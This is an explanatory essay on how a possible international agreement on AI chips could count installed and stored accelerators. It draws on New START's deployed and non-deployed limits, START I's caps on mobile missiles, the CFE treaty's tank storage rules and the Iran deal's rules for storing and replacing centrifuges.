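# Installed and stored AI chips: using New START's deployed and non-deployed categories to count them

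## Why would an agreement treat a running AI chip differently from one in a warehouse?

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors designed for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The most capable models need thousands of them working together, so researchers have proposed international agreements that would restrict the chips much as arms control treaties restrict weapons, for instance by capping production or forbidding large holdings outside inspected buildings. No such agreement exists. Anyone drafting one would have to decide which chips to count, because at any moment some are running in data centers and others are in boxes, awaiting repair, or kept as spares.

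Nuclear arms negotiators faced a similar difficulty with missiles and their silos. New START, the US-Russian treaty in force from 2011 to 2026, sorted weapons into deployed and non-deployed and set limits that accounted for both. Whether the same sorting could work for AI chips depends a good deal on how companies buy, house and use them.

### From chip to cluster

The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define AI chips as specialized circuits designed primarily for AI computation, but concede that no clear line separates them from other advanced chips. Their draft treaty therefore counts computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion operations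 per second on 16-bit numbers, the speed of one Nvidia H100.

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, also uses H100-equivalents but compares chips mainly by their speed on 8-bit numbers. By this measure, one Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s, so a warehouse holding a million TPUv7s would count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

An accelerator does no useful work until someone mounts it in a server, a computer that also supplies ordinary processors, storage and network ports. A server commonly holds eight accelerators. A rack is a cabinet that holds several servers, though in some newer products, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 with its 72 accelerators, the whole rack works as one machine. A fast network joins many racks into a cluster, because training a large model means splitting one enormous calculation among chips that must keep exchanging results.

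A building that houses running AI chips has to supply electricity and remove heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 megawatts, enough to require large water-cooled chiller plants. A hundred H100-equivalents fit, with their cooling, in a 12-meter container.

### Why anyone would limit chips

Progress in AI comes from better algorithms and more computing power. Algorithms are hard to count, but chips are expensive physical objects that few companies can make. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines.

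The draft by Scher and colleagues shows how a limit on chips can stand in for a limit on what people do with them. Its purpose is to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would prohibit any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual steps of arithmetic), and it would also prohibit concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A short calculation connects the two numbers:

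time to reach the threshold = 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

Sixteen H100s running at their rated speed would need about two years to do the same training that ten thousand could do in 28 hours. Real training runs achieve only part of the rated speed, so both times would be longer, but the ratio between them would stay the same. This difference is the reason to worry about large collections of chips and leave small ones alone.

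Other limits come from rivalry between states. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* argues that US policy should manage the country's computing advantage over China, which it estimates at roughly ten to one. It compares the two countries by their stocks of processors, weighted by effectiveness. When US officials drew up export rules in January 2025, they feared that the American lead could erode if competitors stockpiled chips, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The Trump administration rescinded those rules. Alper and Nellis of Reuters later described a proposal for Washington to decide how many chips each country gets. Officials also considered a cap of 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips for any one Chinese company and a million comparable chips for China as a whole, according to Gadget Review's *US Weighs 75K Cap Per Chinese Customer on Nvidia H200 Chips*.

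A production cap limits how many new chips factories make. An export quota limits sales, so a chip counts against the quota when it is sold, even if the buyer never plugs it in. A stockpile limit restricts how many chips a state or company holds at one time. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, of which two include production caps and seven include a registry of where chips are. Their categories don't include a general ceiling on total holdings, so the stockpile limit is the least developed of these ideas. It is also the one where it matters most whether a chip is running or in a box.

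### One chip, from factory to scrap

Suppose an American cloud company orders a server with eight Nvidia accelerators. TSMC fabricates the processor for one of them on a silicon wafer. A packaging plant joins the processor to its memory, and technicians test the result. The chip now works, but it still belongs to Nvidia or a distributor and isn't computing anything.

A server maker buys the chip, mounts it in a chassis with seven others, and delivers the server to a cloud company. If the data hall is ready, the server goes straight in. If the power connection or the cooling is late, the server waits in a warehouse, fully paid for. Once a crew slides it into a rack and connects the electricity, cooling and network, the chip is installed in the everyday sense and can run jobs. The cloud company may never run a job on the chip, because it rents the server to an AI developer in another city.

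Some months later, the chip develops a fault. A technician replaces the server with one from the operator's stock of working spares, and the faulty chip goes to a repair bench or back to the manufacturer. If the repair succeeds, the chip may return to the hall or become a spare. Eventually the owner sells it second-hand or sends it to a recycler. Its life is short by the standards of military hardware. The website If Anyone Builds It, companion to a 2025 book on superintelligence, says AI chips typically last only a few years.

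The chip had an owner at every step but a user only while it was in the data hall, and that user was a different company. Most developers of leading models likewise do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. An agreement that put its limits on owners would fall mostly on these five companies, even though their customers might be doing the training it was meant to restrain.

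Public data follow the same split. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats how much computing capacity exists, who owns it and who uses it as separate questions, and the institute maintains a data set for each. Whether a given chip is switched on is a fourth question. The ownership figures are based on acquisitions, so they can include chips that are still in their boxes. The usage figures cover five large developers, so subtracting use from ownership would not show how many chips are in warehouses.

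Location is harder to establish than ownership. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's figures, put the world total at 20.2 million leading AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to an owning company. (Epoch AI often counts in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips may differ.) Epoch AI's catalog of data centers locates only 15% of the total, but it aims to cover only large sites, and a more determined search would find more.

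### What New START was

Missiles and launchers can be separated in a similar way. A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that holds and fires a missile. A silo can stand empty, and a missile can be kept in storage. The United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010 to continue the verified reduction of their long-range nuclear forces, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. It capped deployed missiles and bombers at 700, and launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not, at 800. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains the larger number as a guard against break-out, a rapid move above the limits using items already held in reserve. Russia suspended its implementation of the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks,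 but their statement included no steps toward limits on arsenals, as Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports. Negotiations on a successor have not begun, according to the association's editorial of the same month, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

New START's expiry also showed how much a limit depends on its definitions. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded that week, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported informal understanding that both countries would stay within the old numbers for six months. Jeffrey Lewis pointed out that the two countries no longer had agreed definitions of what those numbers counted. Speaking as either government, he said a deployed weapon was now "whatever I want it to be." A ceiling on "installed" chips would have the same weakness unless the parties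 first agreed on what counts as installing a chip.

### The trouble with a single count

If two states each have 100,000 H100-equivalents, and one runs all of them while the other runs 60,000 and keeps 40,000 in a warehouse, the first does two thirds more computing. A single ceiling of 100,000 on all chips would still treat the two states identically. The draft by Scher and colleagues also treats running and stored chips alike, on a small scale. Its limit of 16 applies to any chips in the same building, so three eight-chip servers would exceed it even in their crates.

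A single ceiling on running and stored chips is simple, which is an advantage when the parties distrust each other, but it creates practical problems. An operator at the ceiling could keep a spare only by giving up a running chip. Replacing an old cluster would also be awkward, because the new machines usually arrive before the old ones leave, and both would count toward the ceiling for some weeks.

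If a ceiling of 60,000 applied only to running chips, the second state would comply. It would still comply with 400,000 chips in its warehouse, because the rule doesn't cover stored chips. Once installed, its 40,000 boxed chips could pass the draft's training threshold in about seven hours at rated speed. Installing them would take longer, because they need roughly 40 megawatts of power, with cooling and network connections to match. A state that already has an empty data hall of that size needs only the time to rack and connect the servers, but a state without one has to build it first. The danger of a stored chip therefore depends partly on whether a facility is ready for it, which a count of chips alone would not show.

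The cost of chips somewhat discourages large reserves. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. At that price, 40,000 would cost around $1.25 billion, and they would age in storage. A cloud company has good reason to avoid that expense, but a government preparing to leave an agreement might accept it, particularly if the rules left it no other lawful way to prepare.

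Scher and colleagues acknowledge that any AI chips, including those under inspection, create a risk of break-out, because a state that has them could abandon the agreement and move quickly. They estimate that if the world scrapped its chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They still prefer to keep the chips for the permitted uses of AI and rely on verification and enforcement. By that reasoning, a chip in storage should worry the other parties less than a running one, since its owner has more left to do before using it.

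But a stored chip is also harder to find. The physical detection methods that Koopmanschap and Barten examine mainly detect cooling equipment and heavy, steady electricity use, and a stored chip needs neither cooling nor power. An agreement that ignored stored chips would leave out the ones that outsiders are least likely to notice for themselves.

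## How did New START separate deployed from non-deployed arms?

A single limit on all chips would discourage keeping spares, and a limit on running chips alone would leave out those in warehouses. New START's negotiators faced a similar choice about missiles and settled on two limits. One covered missiles in their launchers and bombers in service. The other covered bombers and launchers, whether the launchers were loaded or empty. Neither limit covered missiles in storage.

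### The three limits

Article II of the *New START Treaty* gave each country seven years to bring its forces within three limits:

- 700 deployed intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), deployed submarine-launched ballistic missiles and deployed heavy bombers;
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers;
- 800 deployed and non-deployed missile launchers and deployed and non-deployed heavy bombers.

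An ICBM is a land-based missile with a range above 5,500 kilometers. A heavy bomber can fly more than 8,000 kilometers or carries long-range nuclear cruise missiles. Only bombers equipped for nuclear weapons counted. Each country chose its own mix within the limits, and both met the limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018, according to *The New START Treaty* (2022), a report by the US Congressional Research Service.

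The limit of 700 covered deployed missiles and bombers, while the limit of 800 covered launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. When a silo held a missile, the missile counted toward the 700 and the silo toward the 800. A deployed bomber has no separate launcher, so it counted once toward each limit. Since every deployed missile sat in a launcher that counted toward the 800, the deployed force was part of the larger total.

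New START limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. It set no general limit on non-deployed launchers and bombers, so a country with 500 deployed missiles and bombers could have 300 non-deployed launchers and bombers rather than just 100. The treaty did limit each country to ten test bombers, and each silo base to one training silo for each type of missile there.

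New START did not limit the number of non-deployed missiles. A government had to keep them at particular kinds of sites, such as storage, repair and production facilities, and could take no more than 30 days to move one between sites.

### What made an item deployed

The definitions are in New START's Protocol, which is legally part of the treaty. The US government explained them to the Senate in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. A land-based launcher was deployed if it contained an ICBM, unless it was a test or training launcher or stood at a space launch facility. Once a submarine had entered the water, each of its launch tubes was deployed if it contained a missile and was not for testing or training. A missile was deployed if it was in or on a deployed launcher, and non-deployed anywhere else, including in a test launcher.

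These tests depend only on where a missile is, not on whether it works or whether a crew is ready to fire it. An equivalent rule for chips would count a server as deployed if it was in its rack, whether or not it was computing.

Bombers needed a different rule because they aren't loaded into launchers. A nuclear-equipped bomber counted as deployed unless its owner had reserved it for testing or it was at a repair or production facility. A bomber with a dead engine at its own air base therefore still counted as deployed, while an airworthy one at a repair plant did not. The negotiators also agreed, as an exception, that American bombers awaiting conversion or elimination at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona would count as deployed until the work was finished, although they were unlikely to fly a mission again.

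Applying the definitions and counting rules to the common cases gives this table:

| Item | Toward 700 | Toward 1,550 | Toward 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile in an operational silo or submarine tube | 1, for the missile | The warheads actually on it | 1, for the launcher |
| Empty silo or submarine tube | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Missile in storage or under repair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test silo, loaded or empty | 0 | 0 | 1 |
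| Nuclear-equipped bomber at its air base | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nuclear-equipped bomber at a repair facility | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bomber converted to carry only non-nuclear weapons | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The treaty also had to specify when its rules began and stopped applying to an item. A missile became subject to the treaty when it first left the factory, and a silo when its door was first installed and closed. Because the United States stores and moves its missiles in stages, the negotiators made the first stage count as the missile, so a spare second stage did not count. A launcher or bomber stayed in the count until its owner converted or eliminated it by an agreed procedure.

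### When a missile comes out for repair

Suppose a crew removes a faulty Minuteman III, the American ICBM, from its silo. The missile and the silo both become non-deployed, and the United States has five days to notify Russia. In September 2022 the United States declared 659 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Removing one missile would have lowered the first number to 658 but left the second at 800, because the empty silo would still have counted as a launcher.

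The repair therefore frees a place under the 700 limit but none under the 800, which also counts spare launchers. If the crew lowers a stored missile into the same silo, both totals return to where they were, and the faulty missile becomes a spare, for which there is no numerical limit. The crew could also leave that silo empty and load another one. Either way, maintenance doesn't force a country at its limit to field a smaller force than the treaty allows.

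Submarines moved between deployed and non-deployed status in batches. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Detailed Data For US Nuclear Forces Counted Under New START Treaty* examined the American figures for 1 September 2012. Of the eight missile submarines based at Bangor, Washington, one had empty tubes, possibly because it was in dry dock, and two were only partly loaded. The six at Kings Bay, Georgia, had 103 missiles in total, enough to fill four submarines.

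The published totals also show this effect. The United States declared a total of 800 launchers and bombers at each half-yearly count from March 2021 to March 2023. The number deployed at those five counts was 651, 665, 686, 659 and 662, according to the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2021) and its later posts. The rise of 21 between the second and third counts could easily have looked like a build-up if the total had not stayed the same.

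### Why the negotiators added a third limit

In July 2009 Presidents Obama and Medvedev agreed to only two limits, one on delivery vehicles (missiles and bombers) of between 500 and 1,100, and one on their warheads of between 1,500 and 1,675. Negotiators then added the limit on launchers during the talks. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, this limit was meant to make break-out harder by restricting the launchers and bombers "available for deployment" beyond those already in use.

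Suppose a country has 700 loaded silos, 400 empty silos in working order, and 400 missiles in storage. If the treaty limited only deployed missiles, to 700, the country would comply. But if it then left the treaty, it could load the empty silos and have 1,100 missiles ready to fire without building anything. Under New START's limit of 800 launchers, loaded or empty, it could keep only 100 of the empty silos, so loading them all would give it 800 ready missiles. The 400 stored missiles would still be lawful, but 300 of them would have no launcher.

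A country could therefore add at most the difference between its two totals to its deployed force by filling its empty launchers and returning its bombers to service. To go beyond 800, it would need new launchers or old ones it had removed from the count and could restore. The 800 limit stayed the same however small the deployed force was, so a country with 540 deployed missiles and bombers could hold as many launchers and bombers in total as a country with 700.

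The limit also constrained ordinary planning. A government that wanted to build a new silo before closing an old one needed room under the limit for both. The United States was at exactly 800, so it would have had to remove a launcher or bomber from the count for each one it added.

### How earlier treaties handled an empty silo

START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, had a simpler rule. It counted each deployed launcher as containing a missile, whether or not one was there, and assigned a fixed number of warheads to every missile of a given type. Removing a missile, whether for repair or permanently, did not change the totals. An empty silo still counted as full until its owner excavated it to a depth of at least eight meters or blew it up to a depth of at least six meters.

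The United States removed the last Peacekeeper missiles from 50 silos in 2005 and Minuteman missiles from another 50 by 2008, but it did not destroy the silos, so all 100 still counted under START I. New START allowed cheaper ways to eliminate a silo, including filling it with gravel, and the Air Force planned to finish doing that by 2017.

START I's rule exaggerated the size of the forces, but it was easier to check because an observer could count silos without knowing what was inside them. New START's numbers were more accurate, but they depended on each country reporting changes and letting inspectors check a sample. The same tradeoff would apply when choosing between the two rules for another kind of equipment.

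The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which came between them, capped deployed warheads without defining "deployed". The United States counted bomber weapons stored near deployed bombers at their bases. Russia counted no bomber weapons because none were on its aircraft. Jeffrey Lewis's complaint about numbers without agreed definitions would have applied to this treaty, which was in force for most of a decade.

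New START gave both countries the same definitions and counted the warheads on each missile. It made an exception for bombers because neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on them. Counting the weapons on board would have given zero, so the negotiators compromised by assigning one warhead to each deployed bomber. This rule kept the count low. In September 2022, the treaty's count credited American bombers with 43 warheads, while *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 300 are stored at American bomber bases.

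### What the two countries declared

September 2022 is the last date for which both countries' totals are public. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) recorded the figures, and the Russian state news agency TASS carried matching ones from the Russian Foreign Ministry. The bottom row here comes from subtracting the first row from the third:

| 1 September 2022 | United States | Russia | Limit |
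|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 659 | 540 | 700 |
| Warheads counted on them | 1,420 | 1,549 | 1,550 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 759 | 800 |
| Non-deployed launchers and bombers | 141 | 219 | None |

Both countries complied, and each had well over 100 non-deployed launchers and bombers. The United States had reached the limit of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, though it could have deployed 41 more missiles or bombers. Russia was one warhead below the maximum, but 160 below the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

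The "non-deployed" category covered a mixture of things, very little of which looks like a reserve built up for a crisis. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* breaks down the 141 American non-deployed launchers and bombers into 58 Minuteman launchers, 60 submarine tubes, 13 B-52 bombers and 10 B-2 bombers. By then each submarine had 20 usable tubes, so the 60 empty ones equaled the capacity of three submarines. Half of the 20 B-2s were non-deployed, meaning under the treaty's definitions that they were at repair or production facilities or reserved for tests.

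Russia also disputed the removal of some American equipment from the count. The United States had disabled four tubes on each missile submarine and modified some B-52s so that they could carry only conventional weapons. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces noted in 2021 that Russia had repeated its objections to the conversion of 56 Trident launchers and 41 B-52s, and to the American treatment of training silos. Russia feared that crews could undo the changes. If the disputed launchers and bombers had still counted, the American total would have been 897. Removing items from both categories can matter as much to a limit as moving them between the two.

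Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) reported that when the United States released its figures for March 2023, just after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the Russian column read "Not provided".

### The empty Minuteman silos

The United States used the gap between the limits most visibly in its ICBM force. In September 2012 it had 449 deployed Minuteman missiles. It later cut the force to 400 but kept 450 silos, so about 50 silos had no missile assigned to them. These are separate from the 100 older silos that the Air Force set out to fill with gravel. Destroying the empty silos as well would have freed 50 places under the 800 limit for other launchers or bombers, but the United States kept them usable.

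Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force had tested a plan to use silos emptied under New START as depots for thorough maintenance of its Minuteman missiles, similar to its scheduled aircraft overhauls. In practice, the empty silos served for both maintenance and rapid reloading, but someone who knew only how many there were could not have told what they were for.

Since New START expired, no law has prevented the United States from filling its empty missile silos. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, published shortly after the expiry, still reported 400 missiles in silos. Air Force Global Strike Command told TWZ that it could put several warheads on each Minuteman and restore nuclear weapons to every B-52 if the president ordered it, but the government had announced no specific plan to enlarge the arsenal. Semafor's *US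 weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported the same month that officials were considering an expansion.

The silos may not stay available for long. The Air Force is preparing to replace Minuteman with a new missile, Sentinel, and has decided to build new silos for it instead of refitting the existing 450. The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* reported in February 2026 that the teams managing the changeover had taken over the first Minuteman silo. If New START were still in force, each new silo would count from the day its door first closed, along with any old silo the Air Force had not yet eliminated.

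In September 2025 Russia proposed that both countries keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired. President Trump called for a new treaty on the day New START lapsed, and the White House said it knew of no temporary agreement. In May 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that Russia still said it would observe the central limits in the near term. Satellite images suggested that Russia had emptied the silos of one missile regiment, at Tatishchevo, to prepare for a newer missile. Under the treaty those silos would have become non-deployed and then deployed again, with a notification at each step. Without the treaty, outside analysts have to work out from photographs whether an empty silo is awaiting a missile or is no longer in use.

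### The weapons in storage

New START limited what each country could deploy, "though not possess", as Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America* puts it. The treaty did not cap stored missiles or stored warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimate the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads, of which about 1,930 are in reserve. The reserve alone is larger than the 1,550 warheads the treaty allowed on deployed missiles and bombers. New START's numerical limits therefore offer no precedent for limiting chips in warehouses.

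When Obama and Medvedev set the goals of the talks in April 2009, they deliberately left out stockpiles of non-deployed weapons. That choice is defensible for missiles, because a long-range missile is of little use in a war without a launcher, and launchers are scarce and comparatively easy to see. Digging a silo or building a submarine takes years and is hard to hide, while a missile can be stored in any large enough building. By capping launchers, the treaty limited how many stored missiles could matter in a short crisis, and nobody had to count every missile in the country.

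The Congressional Research Service explains that each country reported where its stored missiles were, and that a missile found anywhere else would be a violation. One sighting would be enough to prove this, whereas proving that a country had exceeded a numerical cap would require finding and counting nearly all of its missiles. The location rule made a secret stockpile riskier to keep, but it did not shrink a declared one.

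This defense works much less well for warheads. A missile already in its silo may have room for more of them, so a country can enlarge its deployed arsenal without adding launchers. Minuteman III originally carried three warheads and now carries one. Filling the 50 spare silos with single-warhead missiles would add 50 warheads, while restoring the original load on the 400 missiles already deployed would add up to 800. Some of those missiles would need new hardware to carry several warheads, and TWZ notes that the time, the cost and the supply of suitable warheads are uncertain.

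Across the whole arsenal, the estimated additions are still large. Kristensen and colleagues think the United States and Russia could each add several hundred stored warheads to their existing launchers. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, published just before the treaty expired, wrote that the two countries could field hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. The 800 limit had prevented the slower and more conspicuous kind of break-out, in which a country fills spare launchers. The quicker kind, adding stored warheads to existing launchers, was restricted only by the 1,550 limit, which applied only to warheads already on missiles and bombers.

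American officials knew this when they asked the Senate to approve the treaty. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* gives the US view that the next negotiations with Russia should address stockpiles of non-deployed nuclear weapons, which still have no agreed limit.

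## Have other agreements limited stored or spare equipment separately?

New START capped launchers but let each country store as many missiles as it liked. Its predecessor, START I, had capped one kind of stored missile. Two agreements on other equipment set stricter limits on what was stored. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe covered tanks and artillery, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran covered the machines that enrich uranium. The Iran deal also had a rule for replacing broken machines, and any agreement on chips would need one too.

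### START I's limit on mobile missiles

START I's main limit allowed each country 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, which contains the treaty text, shows that a separate article limited each country to 250 non-deployed ICBMs of the types made for mobile launchers (trucks or railcars) and 110 non-deployed mobile launchers. Most other stored missiles had no overall ceiling. *START I*, a legal analysis of the treaty, notes that they "are not numerically limited".

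The treaty's definitions explain much of the difference. Even an empty silo counted as full, so a stored missile had no uncounted silo to go into. A mobile launcher counted as deployed only if it carried a missile or the rules treated it as carrying one. An empty launcher therefore did not count toward the 1,600, and neither did a missile in a warehouse, so a crew that loaded the missile onto the launcher would have created an extra weapon.

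One purpose of these side limits was to restrict break-out with launchers and missiles outside the main count, according to the US government's commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*. With 110 spare launchers, a country could add at most 110 mobile missiles this way, about 7% of the 1,600. The real figure would have been lower because the 110 included test launchers and launchers for training crews.

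The other purpose was to prevent rapid reload, in which a crew fires one missile and quickly loads another. START I defined this as reloading a silo in less than 12 hours or a mobile launcher in less than four, and banned equipment designed to do it. The treaty also limited the spares at each base. A mobile missile base could have two spare missiles and two empty launchers of each type, and had to store them separately. A silo base could have either two spare missiles and six sets of loading equipment, or four missiles and two sets. Because reloading takes both, a base could have more of one if it had less of the other.

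The cap on mobile missiles applied to whole types. The United States had never tested or deployed its Peacekeeper missile on a mobile launcher, but the treaty listed it as a mobile type, so a Peacekeeper in storage counted toward the limit of 250. The cap was also the only part of START I that could force a country to destroy missiles, but the negotiators exempted retired types with a single warhead, which in practice meant the Soviet SS-25.

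A cap on stored missiles is hard to check without knowing how many missiles exist. START I let the United States monitor Russia's production of mobile missiles, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. Monitors at a factory's exits could inspect the containers and vehicles leaving it. The United States could then subtract deployed and destroyed missiles from the number produced to estimate how many should be in storage.

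START I expired in December 2009, and New START did not renew the cap. New Paradigms Forum's *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* objected that a Russian mobile launcher could now travel with a reload vehicle and any number of extra missiles. It argued that this favored Russia, which was investing heavily in mobile missiles, over the United States, which kept its ICBMs in silos.

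### The European treaty's tanks

The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990. Like New START, it set an overall limit and a smaller one within it, but its overall limit covered the stored weapons themselves. The text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, with no more than 16,500 in active units. An alliance with 20,000 tanks therefore had to keep at least 3,500 in storage. The limits for artillery were 20,000 overall and 17,000 in active units, and those for armored combat vehicles were 30,000 and 27,300.

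The Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, an American commentary on the treaty, says the lower limit was meant to make a large attack harder. The Federation's *Article IX*, a companion commentary on later articles, adds that the NATO countries also designed the storage rules to protect equipment the United States already kept in Germany for arriving troops. The storage category therefore served an existing American practice as well as the general aim of preventing surprise attacks.

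The treaty formally defined a storage site but not an "active unit", and every tank outside a storage site counted as active, even if it was in an ordinary army depot. A storage site needed a continuous fence at least 1.5 meters high, with no more than three gates for equipment. It could not contain a firing range or a training area, and only guards, site staff and maintenance crews could work there. The owner had to tell the other countries where each site was and how many weapons of each type it held. A government that wanted a tank to count as stored therefore had to put it where the other countries could check.

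Taking a tank out of storage for an exercise required 42 days' notice of the dates, destination and intended use. The tank had to return within 42 days of leaving, and it still counted as stored while it was out. Each alliance could have up to 550 tanks out on these terms at once, so one with 16,500 active tanks could briefly have 17,050 outside storage, plus a few under repair.

Repairs had a simpler procedure, with an allowance large enough for routine work but too small to hide a mobilization. A country could remove up to 10% of the tanks at a site for maintenance, to a maximum of ten, without telling anyone in advance. A site with 40 tanks could have four out for repair, and a site with 400 could have ten.

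The treaty also allowed for periods when a country held both old and new equipment, a problem an operator would face when replacing a cluster under a single chip ceiling. A country at its limit could make room for new tanks by retiring old ones, which stopped counting before they were scrapped. To prevent governments from building up a reserve of supposedly retired weapons, the treaty limited each country to 250 items awaiting disposal, or 1% of its holdings if that was more. It also exempted weapons in production or used only for research, provided the numbers matched the country's normal practice. As an example of a mismatch, the commentary describes a country that had always kept about 50 tanks for research and suddenly declared 500.

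The treaty allowed each alliance up to 740 armored bridge-laying vehicles in active units and any number in storage sites. According to the commentary, these vehicles mattered less than tanks. The negotiators therefore capped total holdings of the weapons they feared most, but for supporting equipment they only required that any excess be kept in storage.

The first serious dispute was about which weapons counted. After signing, the Soviet Union argued that the limits did not cover tanks and artillery belonging to its naval infantry, coastal defense, civil defense and strategic missile forces. The other countries disagreed, and ratification stalled for several months until a compromise in which the Soviet Union made legally binding commitments about those weapons. A chip agreement could face the same argument if a government moved accelerators to an agency or company that it considered exempt.

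The treaty's main effect was a steep cut in Soviet forces, while NATO's changed little, according to the reference article *CFE Treaty*. According to the same article, the agreement probably would not have been conceivable if the Cold War had not been nearly over. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

### Iran's surplus centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gas form to separate out the isotope that reactors and bombs need. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers pipe many together in a cascade that enriches it a little more at each stage. In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers and the European Union to limit its centrifuges in return for relief from sanctions.

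The text of the Iran nuclear deal, part of UN Security Council *Resolution 2231* (2015), allowed Iran 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, at its main enrichment plant at Natanz for ten years. They could be arranged in no more than 30 cascades, or linked groups. Iran had nearly 20,000 IR-1s before the deal and agreed to reduce them to 6,100, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute. The other 1,000 or so were at Fordow, an underground plant where Iran stopped enriching uranium.

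Iran could store its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them. It moved more than 13,000 into one hall at Natanz, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitored them continuously. It also had to remove and store the equipment that had connected them, including pipework, valves and the inverters that supply power at the right frequency. Natanz had room for more than 50,000 centrifuges, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, so if Iran had removed only the machines, it could have put them back fairly quickly. The equivalent for a data center would be to remove the power connections, cooling pipes and network cables along with the servers.

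Centrifuges spin very fast and break regularly, so a fixed limit with no provision for spares would have shrunk Iran's permitted capacity year by year. The deal handled a failure in four steps:

1. An IR-1 in a permitted cascade fails.
2. IAEA inspectors confirm the failure before Iran removes the machine.
3. Iran takes one IR-1 from the monitored hall.
4. Iran installs it in place of the broken one.

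The number of installed machines returned to 5,060, and the store had one fewer. The second step prevented Iran from declaring a working centrifuge broken, drawing a replacement and keeping both. The replacement also had to be of the same type. Otherwise, Iran could have raised its output by replacing broken centrifuges with the more advanced IR-2m machines that were also in the hall, while the count stayed at 5,060.

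The store was very large for a spare pool, with about two and a half machines for each one still enriching at Natanz. The deal set no target for reducing it, so it would shrink only as spares replaced failed machines. Iran could make new IR-1s only once the stock had fallen to 500, and then no faster than the average rate at which they were breaking. That clause comes closer than anything in the other two agreements to basing the size of a reserve on maintenance needs. Calculating an equivalent number for chips would require data on how often they fail.

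### Installed, and receiving gas

A centrifuge can be installed in a cascade without being fed gas, so the IAEA's reports on Iran distinguish installed cascades from those being fed. Crisis Group quotes one report that listed six installed IR-2m cascades with up to 1,044 machines and two IR-4 cascades with up to 348, "of which a number were being used". Both totals come to 174 machines per cascade, so the inspectors may have counted each cascade as full instead of checking every machine. In another case, Iran told the agency that it planned to install more centrifuges and start up some it had recently installed, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

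The deal limited installed centrifuges, so an idle one in a cascade still counted toward the limit of 5,060. This was safer for the other parties because opening a valve takes far less time than building a cascade. A limit on centrifuges receiving gas would have let Iran install thousands more and leave them idle. Similarly, a server that is racked and cabled but has no job to run can be put to use much faster than a new one can be installed.

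### How the Iran deal's counts fared

The storage rule worked while Iran cooperated. About a year after President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, the IAEA still reported that every stored centrifuge had remained under continuous monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *Iran’s centrifuge use questioned by UN atomic watchdog*. In February 2021 Iran stopped allowing the extra inspections that the deal required. In June 2022, at Iran's request, the agency removed the equipment it had installed to monitor the deal, including 27 cameras (IAEA 2023).

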